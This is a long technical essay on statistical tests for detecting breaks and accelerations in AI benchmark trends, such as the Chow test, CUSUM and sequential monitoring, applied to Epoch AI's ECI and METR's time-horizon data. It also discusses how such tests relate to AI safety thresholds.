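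In a Bayesian change-point model, the analyst assigns a probability to each possible break date and to there being no break, then revises these according to how well each version predicted the scores. A version with more coefficients spreads its predictions over more possible outcomes. This counts against it, so no separate penalty for flexibility is needed. If the example has exactly one break, and the analyst starts with equal odds on the three dates and vague assumptions about the lines, the probabilities are 5% for a break after the third model, 46% after the fourth and 49% after the fifth, so reporting a single date would hide the uncertainty.

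Starting odds matter most when the evidence is modest. The BIC gap between the two lines and the parabola corresponds to odds of roughly ten to one in favour of the two lines. Someone who initially thought smooth progress ten times as likely as a sharp break would end up undecided. The evidence from METR's real data is weaker still. In a forum comment, Korenblit fitted a Bayesian broken line with a bend in early 2024. In the combination of curves that predicted best, the broken line received 64% of the weight and a straight line received the rest. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win".

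Analysts can also compare curves by holding back some scores and testing how well each curve forecasts them. A curve that is too flexible may fit the noise in the old data, but it will then forecast badly. Epoch AI used this method in its April comparison of eight curves. It fitted each curve to the scores of the earliest models, forecast later scores, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process. Its main measure was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also removed observations one at a time to see whether a different curve would perform best.

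In the example, the parabola forecasts the seventh and eighth models better than the two lines do, although it fits the full series less well. With only six models available, the second line is fitted to just three scores and comes out too flat. Held-out forecasting is therefore slow to show a recent break, even a real one. It also provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because successive forecasts share most of their data.

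### Why AI series are awkward

All these methods work best with long series of regular, independent measurements, but AI series are usually short. METR's first suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 relied on six data points (*METR time horizons now 10x year*), though later data supported it. In the TasteVal series, only six models came out before the break, and the estimated doubling time of 14 months for that period has a 95% interval of 6.6 to 54 months. The evidence for a break can therefore be strong even when the slope ratio is very uncertain.

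Release dates are also uneven. TasteVal's first six models appeared over about 30 months, and the other eleven in less than a year. Least squares gives each model the same weight, so the busiest period has the most influence on a single line. An analyst can even out the dates by repeating each record daily until the next one, but the copies then look like new evidence. Repeating each score in the example ten times raises F from 53 to about 1,000 without adding any information. When Epoch AI used daily data, it checked its results by removing whole blocks of consecutive days, which avoids treating each day as a separate observation.

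A frontier series can only rise, because it leaves out every model that falls short of the record. If progress stalled for a year, the series would gain no points, and the fitted line would begin to flatten only when the next record arrived. The errors are also not independent, since a lucky record makes the next one harder to set. An ordinary bootstrap ignores this and produces artificial series that sometimes fall. A better simulation would generate all the releases, keep only the records, and search those for a break.

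Estimates for different models also share errors because the models take the same tests. In a January note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects other models too, so METR considers comparisons between models somewhat more certain than the individual figures. Shared errors do the most harm in the hardest tasks, because there they mainly affect the newest models and can bend the end of the trend line.

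To allow for shared errors, Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks as well as the runs and repeated the search on each resample. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the resamples, at GPT-5.4 in 20%, and at a nearby release in most of the rest. When they left out the two newest models, 82% of the resamples still had a significant break, so it is much more certain that a break occurred than when it occurred.

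Errors can also persist from one model to the next, for example when a developer builds several models with the same data and methods. Ignoring this persistence can lead a researcher to mistake noise for a break. In a study of climate data, *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) found that persistent errors raised the critical value for a test of acceleration from the usual 1.96 to about 2.5.

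The size of the errors varies as well. In an earlier version of the ECI, Epoch AI's interval for GPT-3.5 was 18 points wide, compared with less than 5 for GPT-5 Pro. The ordinary F test assumes constant error variance, so Hansen recommends the related Wald test, which can allow for the difference.

The newest model poses the same problem as Fable 5.2, because a single high score fits a jump in level and a change in slope equally well. In the example, the sixth model scored 125, 4 points above the line through the first five. A jump implied that the seventh model would score about 129, and a change in slope after the fifth implied 133. The seventh model scored 132, which favoured the change in slope.

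One or two scores cannot show whether a trend has changed, so searches for a break usually exclude dates close to the end of the series, where Hansen notes that they have little power. After METR's very uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could be real or "just a statistical artifact".

### Sharp breaks and smooth acceleration

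Two lines can suggest a break in a series that accelerates smoothly, as in the earlier example of yearly scores. Vera-Valdés proved that, for a broad class of such curves, two lines fit better than one wherever the analyst splits the series. As the series grows longer, the noise matters less, and a test that only compares one line with two becomes practically certain to report a break that isn't there.

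The comparison is better if it includes smooth curves from the start. The post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* fitted a parabola to the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found it much better than a straight line. Two lines with a break in March 2024 were another candidate for the same data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared four smooth trends in a Bayesian model, including a straight line and a parabola, and found that all four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The straight line's average forecast for reaching a 50% time horizon of 125 years was July 2032, and the parabola's was December 2029.

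Even a long series may not be enough to determine the shape of a trend. Vera-Valdés used 56 years of monthly temperatures to compare a parabola with a curve whose acceleration gradually weakens. Once the linear trend was accounted for, the nonlinear parts of the two curves had a correlation of 0.97. The parabola fitted better, but when Vera-Valdés extended both curves to 2050, their 95% bands overlapped at every date.

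With enough new scores, an analyst can eventually tell a parabola from two straight lines, because the parabola keeps getting steeper. In the example, the forecasts differ by only 1.5 points for the ninth model but by 11 for the twelfth. If the two lines are right and the analyst does not refit the parabola as scores arrive, the twelfth model's score should be the first to fall outside the parabola's 95% prediction interval. At one release every two months, the analyst would have to wait eight months for that score.

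An analyst who can still run older models could use them to tell the curves apart immediately. Four models before the start of the example series, the first straight line gives a score of 84, while the parabola gives 98 because, followed backwards, it has passed its lowest point and turned upwards. An exponential curve would flatten out instead, so its gap from the line would be smaller. The old model must also be strong enough to get some questions right, since a score of zero fits either curve.

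More scores from around the suspected date would help too, because the segments before and after a sharp break should each be straight, whereas a smooth curve leaves a slight bend in both. These scores can come from models that set no record, provided that the analyst compares like with like, such as successive versions from one developer. Comparing leading and trailing developers can expose a flawed scale, and it would also help distinguish a sharp break from a smooth curve, because a sharp break caused by a new method should appear in each developer's scores when it adopts that method.

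The distinction matters for rules that a break would trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a threshold that applies when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for three months. It recommends measuring the trend over a fixed period, because a moving baseline could hide a steady acceleration. If annual gains are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 points, progress is five times as fast in the third year as in the first, and eleven times as fast in the sixth. But it is never more than three times as fast as in the year before, and that ratio falls to 1.2 by the sixth year.

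## Detecting a break while it is happening

An analyst who wants to act on a break has to test for one after every release, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the analyst draws a trend line and then, after each new model, tests whether the models released since the line was drawn differ from it on average, with a 5% false positive rate per test. If the trend never changes and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five releases, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred.

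Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, concluded that an ordinary test for a break, repeated whenever new data arrive, is certain to report one eventually, even if none has happened. Random errors partly cancel out, so their running total after n releases is typically about √n times the size of a single error, and an ordinary test raises its limit in proportion to √n. But the total sometimes strays further than usual, and given enough time it will cross any such limit. Sequential methods avoid this by setting a stricter limit at the start, which allows for all the later tests.

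### Page's cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known sequential method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up small departures from the expected value that would be unremarkable individually. After each reading, the analyst updates the sum:

new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k)

Here y is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds its expected value. The allowance k is usually half the size of the shift the analyst wants to detect, so k = 0.5 is used for a shift of one standard deviation. While nothing has changed, the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero, which is its minimum. The method signals a break when the sum passes a threshold h.

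The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through fifteen simulated readings with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first seven come from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth on, the mean is about 56.5.

| Reading | Value | Standard deviations above 50 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
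| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm goes off at the twelfth reading, the fifth at the new level. The highest of the fifteen values is the fourth, which came before the shift, so an analyst who watched only for record readings would have reacted at the wrong time. The method is worse at dating the change than at detecting it. A common estimate of when the change began is the first reading after the sum was last at zero. Here that is the second reading, which is six readings too early.

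The main weakness of Page's rule is that the analyst has to choose in advance what size of shift to look for. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) points out that a poor choice can make a change much harder to detect. The textbook's figures show how much this choice matters. The cumulative sum takes 10 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a simple rule that reacts only to single readings more than three standard deviations from the mean takes 44. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simple rule is slightly faster, at 2.0 readings against 2.6. Many analysts therefore run both.

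An analyst who has a reason to expect a change, such as a new training method, can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. In the textbook's example, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 readings, if the shift is present from the start. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 readings.

### False alarms against delay

*TWIN* (2025), a paper on online monitoring, gives three aims for a good monitor: it should control false alarms, find small changes and find large ones quickly. These aims conflict, because a lower threshold shortens the detection delay but lets more noise through. Lorden worked out the exchange rate in 1971, as Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, explain. When false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay of the best possible rule is roughly

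delay ≈ ln(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ I

where I is the average amount of evidence that each reading provides after the change. For independent, normally distributed readings and a shift of d standard deviations, I is d²/2. Page's rule achieves this delay, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay for the same rate of false alarms.

Because the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, making them ten times rarer adds only about five readings. Noise has a much larger effect. Doubling it quadruples the delay, because the same shift is then half as many standard deviations.

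Five readings can still take a long time to collect when each one is a record-setting AI model. Suppose a new record on the ECI arrives every two months, scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the rate of progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. The next records will typically be 2.3, 4.7, 7.0 and 9.3 points above the old trend. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the cumulative sum passes its threshold at the fourth record, after eight months. With these settings, a monitor set to detect only rises would give a false alarm about once in 930 records, or 155 years. Lowering h to 2 detects the change only two months sooner and raises the false alarm rate to about one every six and a half years.

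Analysts can also avoid false alarms by reacting only to very large changes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, for example, sets its threshold at five times the baseline rate of improvement. The analyst compares a company's newest frontier model with one that the same company released at least three months earlier. If the fixed baseline is 14 points a year, the expected gain over three months is 3.5 points, and the alarm requires a gain of 17.5. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, chance would produce the extra 14 points about once in 2,000 comparisons.

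The same rule would not work for a doubling. Over three months, a doubled rate adds only 3.5 points, and chance alone would produce that gap in one comparison out of five. Over a year, it adds 14 points, as many as a fivefold rate adds in three months. The paper uses this match to reconcile Anthropic's threshold, a doubled rate for a year, with OpenAI's, a fivefold rate for "several months". Both changes are about equally easy to tell from noise, but the doubling takes nine months longer to show.

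Some of the delay comes from when models are developed and released, not from statistics. A new model's score reflects progress made before that model could help with research, so any acceleration it causes will appear only in its successors' scores. A company may also use a model internally well before releasing it publicly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a company could postpone a release to stay below the threshold, and suggests that auditors may need to examine unreleased models.

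### Boundaries for an estimated trend

Page's rule assumes that the analyst knows the trend and the size of the noise before monitoring begins. When estimated from a dozen models, both are rough. If the estimated slope is slightly too low, later scores will drift above the line even though the rate of progress has not changed, and the cumulative sum will falsely indicate a break.

Chu and colleagues proposed two procedures for this situation. In the simpler one, the analyst estimates the trend from a calibration period, adds up the errors of all later forecasts, and compares the total with a boundary. The boundary widens over time, fast enough that if there is no break, the chance of ever crossing it stays at a chosen level, such as 5%. Kirch and Weber find the approach attractive because it limits false alarms but is still practically certain to catch a real change eventually. Both guarantees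 are approximations that hold for long calibration periods.

*Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) gives a later family of boundaries, whose simplest member is

boundary = c√m(1 + n/m)

Here m is the number of readings in the calibration period, n is the number since then, and c sets the false alarm rate. A monitor that watches only for rises and accepts a 5% risk would use c = 1.96. With 13 calibration models, the boundary is 7.6 standard deviations at the first new record and rises by about 0.5 with each later one. If the rate of progress doubles, as in the ECI example, the total typically reaches 7.8 after four records, below the boundary of 9.2, and 11.7 after five, above the boundary of 9.8. The alarm therefore goes off after ten months, two months later than with Page's rule and a known trend. The real delay would be longer, because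 this boundary is meant for readings around a constant level, and extending a sloping line adds uncertainty.

A late break is harder to detect because the boundary has widened by then. If the doubling began after another 26 records, the boundary would already be at 21, and the alarm would take sixteen months to sound. One remedy is to drop old readings by using a moving window. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) found in simulations that such tests compare well with one of Chu and colleagues' procedures when the change occurs late. Another remedy, used in the 2013 paper, is to combine the boundary with Page's idea of restarting the sum whenever it reaches a new low. The delay then depends less on when the break comes.

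All of these procedures need a calibration period that is free of breaks, or at least assumed to be (Knorre, Wagner and Grupe 2020, *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions*). This is difficult for AI because a period that starts before the first reasoning models probably contains a break, while one that starts with them has only 13 records. If progress was already accelerating during the calibration period, the fitted line will be too steep at first and the noise will look larger than it is. Both errors can hide a later break.

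### A simulated doubling of AI progress

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their index, on which the ECI is based, would reveal a sudden acceleration. Nobody knows the true dates of breaks in real AI progress, so they used simulated data with known break dates.

In the researchers' simulated example, 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Their capability rises at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and at a faster constant rate after that, with random noise added. The difficulty of the 30 benchmarks rises at the original rate throughout. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores below 5% or above 95% because they are poor measures of capability. The detection method has to estimate each model's capability from the remaining scores alone.

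The method then fits two joined lines to the reconstructed scores, focusing on frontier models and using the breakpoint that gives the best fit. If the ratio of their slopes exceeds a threshold, the method reports an acceleration. Ho and colleagues repeated this for accelerations of two, four and eight times, for noise levels from half to four times the baseline, and for cases in which all models accelerated or only a quarter did (a tenth, according to the paper's appendix).

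With baseline noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had by far the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from the lowest level to the highest made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only some did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

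The effect of noise is about what theory predicts. After a slope change, each new score lies further from the old line, and the evidence it provides grows with the square of that distance. The total evidence therefore grows roughly with the cube of time. Since the highest noise level was eight times the lowest, collecting the same amount of evidence should take four times as long (8^(2/3)). By the same reasoning, detecting a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long as detecting a doubling, but in the simulation it took only slightly less time.

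The method's many false alarms may explain this. In simulated series without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. It will therefore sometimes report a break soon after a real one by chance, whatever the size of the break. This means its detection time of two to three months is not comparable with the eight months for Page's rule with h = 5, which almost never gives a false alarm.

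Real data would also be harder to monitor. The simulated scores follow the same equation that the method uses to reconstruct capability, and their errors are independent. In real data, models that take the same tests share errors, and set-ups change. The assumption that the noise is normally distributed is also doubtful, because Ho and colleagues got conflicting results when they tested it on their real data.

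Ho and colleagues present the method as a monitoring tool that can flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and they advise combining it with other evidence. They call it "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that methods from sequential testing might make it more reliable.

### What an alarm is worth

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose an acceleration begins in 5% of the periods tested, and the method catches 90% of them. In 1,000 periods, 50 would contain an acceleration, and the method would catch 45. It would also give false alarms in 38% of the other 950 periods, or 361. Only 45 of the 406 alarms, or 11%, would be real.

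The 38% comes from the simulation, while the 5% and the 90% are illustrative. The chance that an alarm is real rises to 25% with the lowest false positive rate that Ho and colleagues found, 14%, and falls to 8% with the highest, 54%. The starting probability matters even more. Someone who thought an acceleration had a 20% chance beforehand, perhaps because a lab had just automated much of its research, should put it at 37% after the alarm.

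The absence of an alarm is more informative here than an alarm. It lowers the probability of an acceleration from 5% to less than 1%. A monitor with many false alarms can therefore still help rule one out, as long as it detects nine out of ten accelerations.

Further signals can make an alarm more convincing. An alarm is 2.4 times as likely when there is an acceleration as when there isn't (90% divided by 38%), so it multiplies the odds of an acceleration by 2.4. If a second signal of the same quality also goes off, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise by the same factor. The probability of a real acceleration goes from 11% to 23%, then to 41% with a third signal and 62% with a fourth. If the test's false positive rate were 5% instead of 38%, a single alarm would raise the probability from 5% to 49%, more than three of the weaker signals together.

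This multiplication is valid only if the signals go wrong for different reasons. If five companies' models all score unusually well on the same new benchmark, the index may overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, and the five scores are then little more than one piece of evidence. Suppose a second index shares most of its benchmarks with the first. When the first gives a false alarm, the second also gives an alarm 80% of the time, and when the first is right, the second does so 95% of the time. The second alarm then raises the probability only from 11% to 13%, rather than to 23%.

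The same problem can arise inside an index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in their method, although the questions would be the same. The ECI and METR's time horizon are also closely related, so a bend in both is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Evidence with different sources of error would be better confirmation. Examples include tests built from unrelated tasks and experiments on how much AI speeds up research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests checking whether spending on computing for training or experiments jumped at the same time, which could show that higher spending, rather than automation, was the cause. Productivity statistics depend less on benchmarks than any of these, but usually take much longer to show a change.

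### Walk-forward analysis

Simulated data may differ from real data in ways that make a monitor look better than it is. Walk-forward analysis tests the monitor on historical data, refitting the trend at each date using only what was known then. Epoch AI used similar held-out forecasts to compare curves, but here the analyst checks whether each new score falls inside the forecast interval.

The series of eight models used earlier to illustrate the Chow test (100, 104, 109, 112, 117, 125, 132 and 141) shows how this works, and how refitting can hide a break:

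| Model | Score | Forecast from all earlier models | 95% interval | Forecast from the first five models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 125 | 121.0 | 118.6 to 123.4 | 121.0 |
| 7 | 132 | 127.9 | 122.4 to 133.4 | 125.2 |
| 8 | 141 | 135.0 | 128.7 to 141.3 | 129.4 |

The sixth model scores above its prediction interval, but the seventh and eighth do not, although progress is now nearly twice as fast. Each refit pulls the line up towards the new scores, and because a straight line now fits badly, the estimated noise grows and the interval widens. If the line from the first five models is kept instead, the gap between it and the new scores grows from 4 points to 7 and then to 12. A walk-forward analysis should therefore record every alarm when it occurs, and it helps to run a fixed baseline alongside the refitted one.

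An analyst can replay any monitoring method on past data and note when it would first have raised an alarm and whether later data confirmed it. This measures the detection delay under real conditions, with uneven releases and shared errors. But it can't show how often a method catches real breaks, because AI has had very few clear ones.

The replay is also fair only if it uses no later knowledge. Old models' ECI scores change as new benchmarks and results arrive, so the analyst has to rebuild the index for each date from the results available at that time. Hindsight can also affect the choice of method in a subtler way, because someone who already knows that the trend bent in 2024 may pick a threshold or calibration period that happens to detect the bend.

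Ho and colleagues carried out one step of a walk-forward analysis. They fitted a line to frontier models released before September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose a cutoff just before reasoning models appeared, which was close to the worst possible time to forecast from. The result indicates how large the error can be at a known break, but a full analysis would also include the many dates when nothing changed.

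## What the tests find in AI benchmark data

The clearest break in the benchmark data so far came in 2024. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the record on the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 1.85 times as fast. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up less, by 40%, starting in October 2024. That would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

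### Epoch AI's first study

The data covered 149 models from December 2021 onwards, 17 of which set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates, none close to either end of the series, and for each one fitted two lines that met at that date. The best pair reduced the typical error to 2.8 points, from about 3.7 for a single straight line. The BIC favoured the pair by odds of 5.7 to one, and when Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the pair had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. A break is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, with a 90% interval for the slope ratio of 1.3 to 3.1.

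Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023. Models from that period have few benchmark results, so their scores have wide intervals. The public index leaves them out for the same reason, but Epoch relaxed its rules to include them. Four of the 17 records date from this period, and they rise from 104 to 119 in just over three months. This steep start makes the old rate of progress look faster. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, the record rose by only about 4 points a year.

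Epoch reports that its conclusions stay much the same when it excludes the early data. But that leaves only two records before the break, GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, and they are less than a point apart. Part of the acceleration may only reflect how little the record rose in the year after GPT-4.

### Eight curves on four measures

The first study didn't compare its bent line with a smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, did so in April 2026 with eight candidate curves, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

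| Curve | Equation | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | Constant within each group |
| Broken line | One line, or two if the BIC prefers them | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but by less each year |
| Parabola | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
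| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch fitted these curves to the ECI, to the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon and to two indices built for the study. One index combined results from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and problems in the style of school competitions. The other used the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 and corrected for lucky guesses and for tasks where no model can get full marks.

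Epoch judged the curves by expanding-window validation, in which it repeatedly forecast held-out scores. For the ECI, the first forecasts used only models released up to June 2024. Epoch chose the six-month error as its main measure in advance.

Epoch AI ran the whole comparison on four versions of each series. The first contained every record, and the second contained only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the best score on each day, with one holding it flat between records and the other interpolating. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

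On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well. Epoch counted a curve among the best if it came first at least 5% of the time when a single model, or a tenth of the days, was left out. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

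The winning curve also depended on hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were about to appear, and nobody can fit a line to them until there are at least two. The result is good evidence that the two groups follow different trends, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the change.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best. That series is very short, so the result is weaker evidence against acceleration than the other three results are for it.

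### Why checkable tasks may have sped up more

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A computer can easily run a program's tests or check a mathematical answer against the right one millions of times. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward, because people may disagree about it and the outcome may take years to appear. The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of tasks that a computer can check.

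WeirdML V2 complicates this explanation, because a computer can check its answers too. But developers have not trained models to work within its limits on attempts and tools, so the developers' choice of what to train for may matter more than whether a computer can check the answers.

METR's evidence on messier tasks mostly shows how well models perform, not how fast they improve. METR's page of estimates shows that models do worse on these tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. But METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed no useful evaluations, but one poor result can't show whether their judgement is improving slowly or merely started from a lower level. Newsroom America summarises the central question as how far progress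 on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

### METR's changing doubling times

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the models included and on the tasks they take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives figures for the original suite and for the one that replaced it in January 2026:

| Models included | Original suite, 170 tasks | Enlarged suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
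| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The long trend therefore combines results from both suites.

The choice of starting date can matter as much as the choice of suite. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2024 figure matches the growth from GPT-4's record of 8.6 minutes in November 2023 to o1's 39 minutes in December 2024. No model beat that GPT-4 record for several months, and a fit that starts with the models of 2024 omits most of this slow period.

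Changing the tasks made the slope steeper because it shortened the horizons of old models and lengthened those of new ones. On the original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August 2025, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the enlarged suite, the same two models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days.

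METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. It also moved to new testing software. GPT-4o and o3 had scored significantly higher on the old software, but METR attributes only a small share of the change to the switch. The enlarged suite still relies heavily on estimates, because people had completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions.

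ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times moved by less than 10% does not contradict this, because that analysis varied the human completion times and kept the tasks the same. Counting failed human attempts, for example, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed how fast they grew. The result therefore shows that the trend is robust to errors in timing, but not that it would hold for a different choice of tasks.

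The November 2026 update changed the suite again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week. On the January suite, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Going from 5.3 to 40 hours took 2.9 doublings in less than a year, or about four months each at most. That roughly agrees with the new figure, although the two horizons come from different suites.

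### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI's favoured explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, a few weeks before the break in METR's data. The ECI break came five months before that release, too early to fit the explanation, although its date may result from forcing the two lines to meet.

Some models that did not reason at length had already improved quickly by then. In the METR estimates that Epoch used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's in April. The reasoning model o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 in October. The intervals overlap widely, so this ranking could be wrong, but the rise began before reasoning models.

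OpenAI's non-reasoning models also began improving faster on the ECI. They gained 1.5 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the year from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

Reinforcement learning could explain these cases, because a developer can use it to improve a model's coding without teaching it to reason at length. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had done this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older form, which uses human ratings to make models more helpful, came too early to be the cause, because OpenAI had already used it in InstructGPT, released in January 2022. Training on checkable answers is a more plausible cause, but developers rarely disclose when they adopted it, so the timing is hard to test.

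More computing at answer time is a third candidate. It should produce a jump in level when models first get time to think, and a lasting change in slope only if computing per answer keeps growing. Reasoning versions of existing models from two Chinese developers give a rough idea of the jump. DeepSeek-V3 had a time horizon of 18 minutes, and DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base, had one of 27 minutes. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140.4 on the ECI, and its reasoning version scored 145.1.

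These pairs can't separate the second explanation from the third, because the reasoning versions had both more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch makes the same point about the whole field, where longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing at answer time all arrived within a few months of one another. To separate them, researchers could run models from before and after the break with the same amount of computing per answer.

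The acceleration could also be an artefact of how both measures are built. For time horizons, the most likely cause is the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, which even a steadily improving model would cross quickly. The timing fits this explanation well, since the best horizon on the enlarged suite rose from 3.6 minutes in November 2023 to 60 minutes by February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

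If the flat range had caused the acceleration, growth should have slowed once models left it. Each doubling took an average of 117 days between 3.6 and 60 minutes, and 113 days between 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. The flat range may have exaggerated progress in 2024, but it can't explain why progress stayed fast in 2025.

A similar check is possible on the ECI. If newer benchmarks stretch the scale above about 127 points, where the break occurred, every developer's progress should seem to speed up at that score. Progress in Meta's Llama models, which did not reason at length, slowed down instead. They gained 14 points in the year to July 2024, when they reached 128, and only 5 points in the next eight and a half months. This evidence is weak because it comes from one company and the scores have wide uncertainty intervals. OpenAI's non-reasoning models did speed up in the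 same range.

Of the four explanations, heavier reinforcement learning on checkable tasks covers the most cases. It can account for the early rise of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the faster trend of reasoning models and perhaps the straight line on WeirdML V2. Reasoning and extra computation at answer time probably added a jump in level a few months later.

### How forecasts of the trend have fared

METR rejects an S-curve for time horizons, even though it would suit an expectation that progress will level off, because growth has not yet slowed. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. A ceiling of a month could fit almost as well as one of a century.

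A more specific forecast, from early 2026, was that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that reinforcement learning had grown quickly because it started as a small part of training. If it uses 1% of a developer's computing power and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power.

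Under this forecast, the slope change is temporary but leaves a permanent level jump. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would lengthen the horizon about 116-fold, compared with 11-fold at the old pace, so later models would stay roughly eleven times ahead of the old trend. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, with no sign of a slowdown. The forecast could still come true in 2027, but the data from its first year are evidence against it.

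Earlier claims that progress was slowing have held up less well. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. A commenter there called this strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. The same month, ryan_greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate but "not much faster", and saw no very large jumps.

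The conclusion that there were no large jumps was reasonable, but the estimated speed of progress depended on the old suite. The step from o3 to GPT-5 implied a doubling time of about 197 days on that suite, and 137 days after METR enlarged it five months later.

Forecasters who expected continued fast growth have also been too cautious. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra then stopped believing that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The time horizon of a working week reported in November supports this change.

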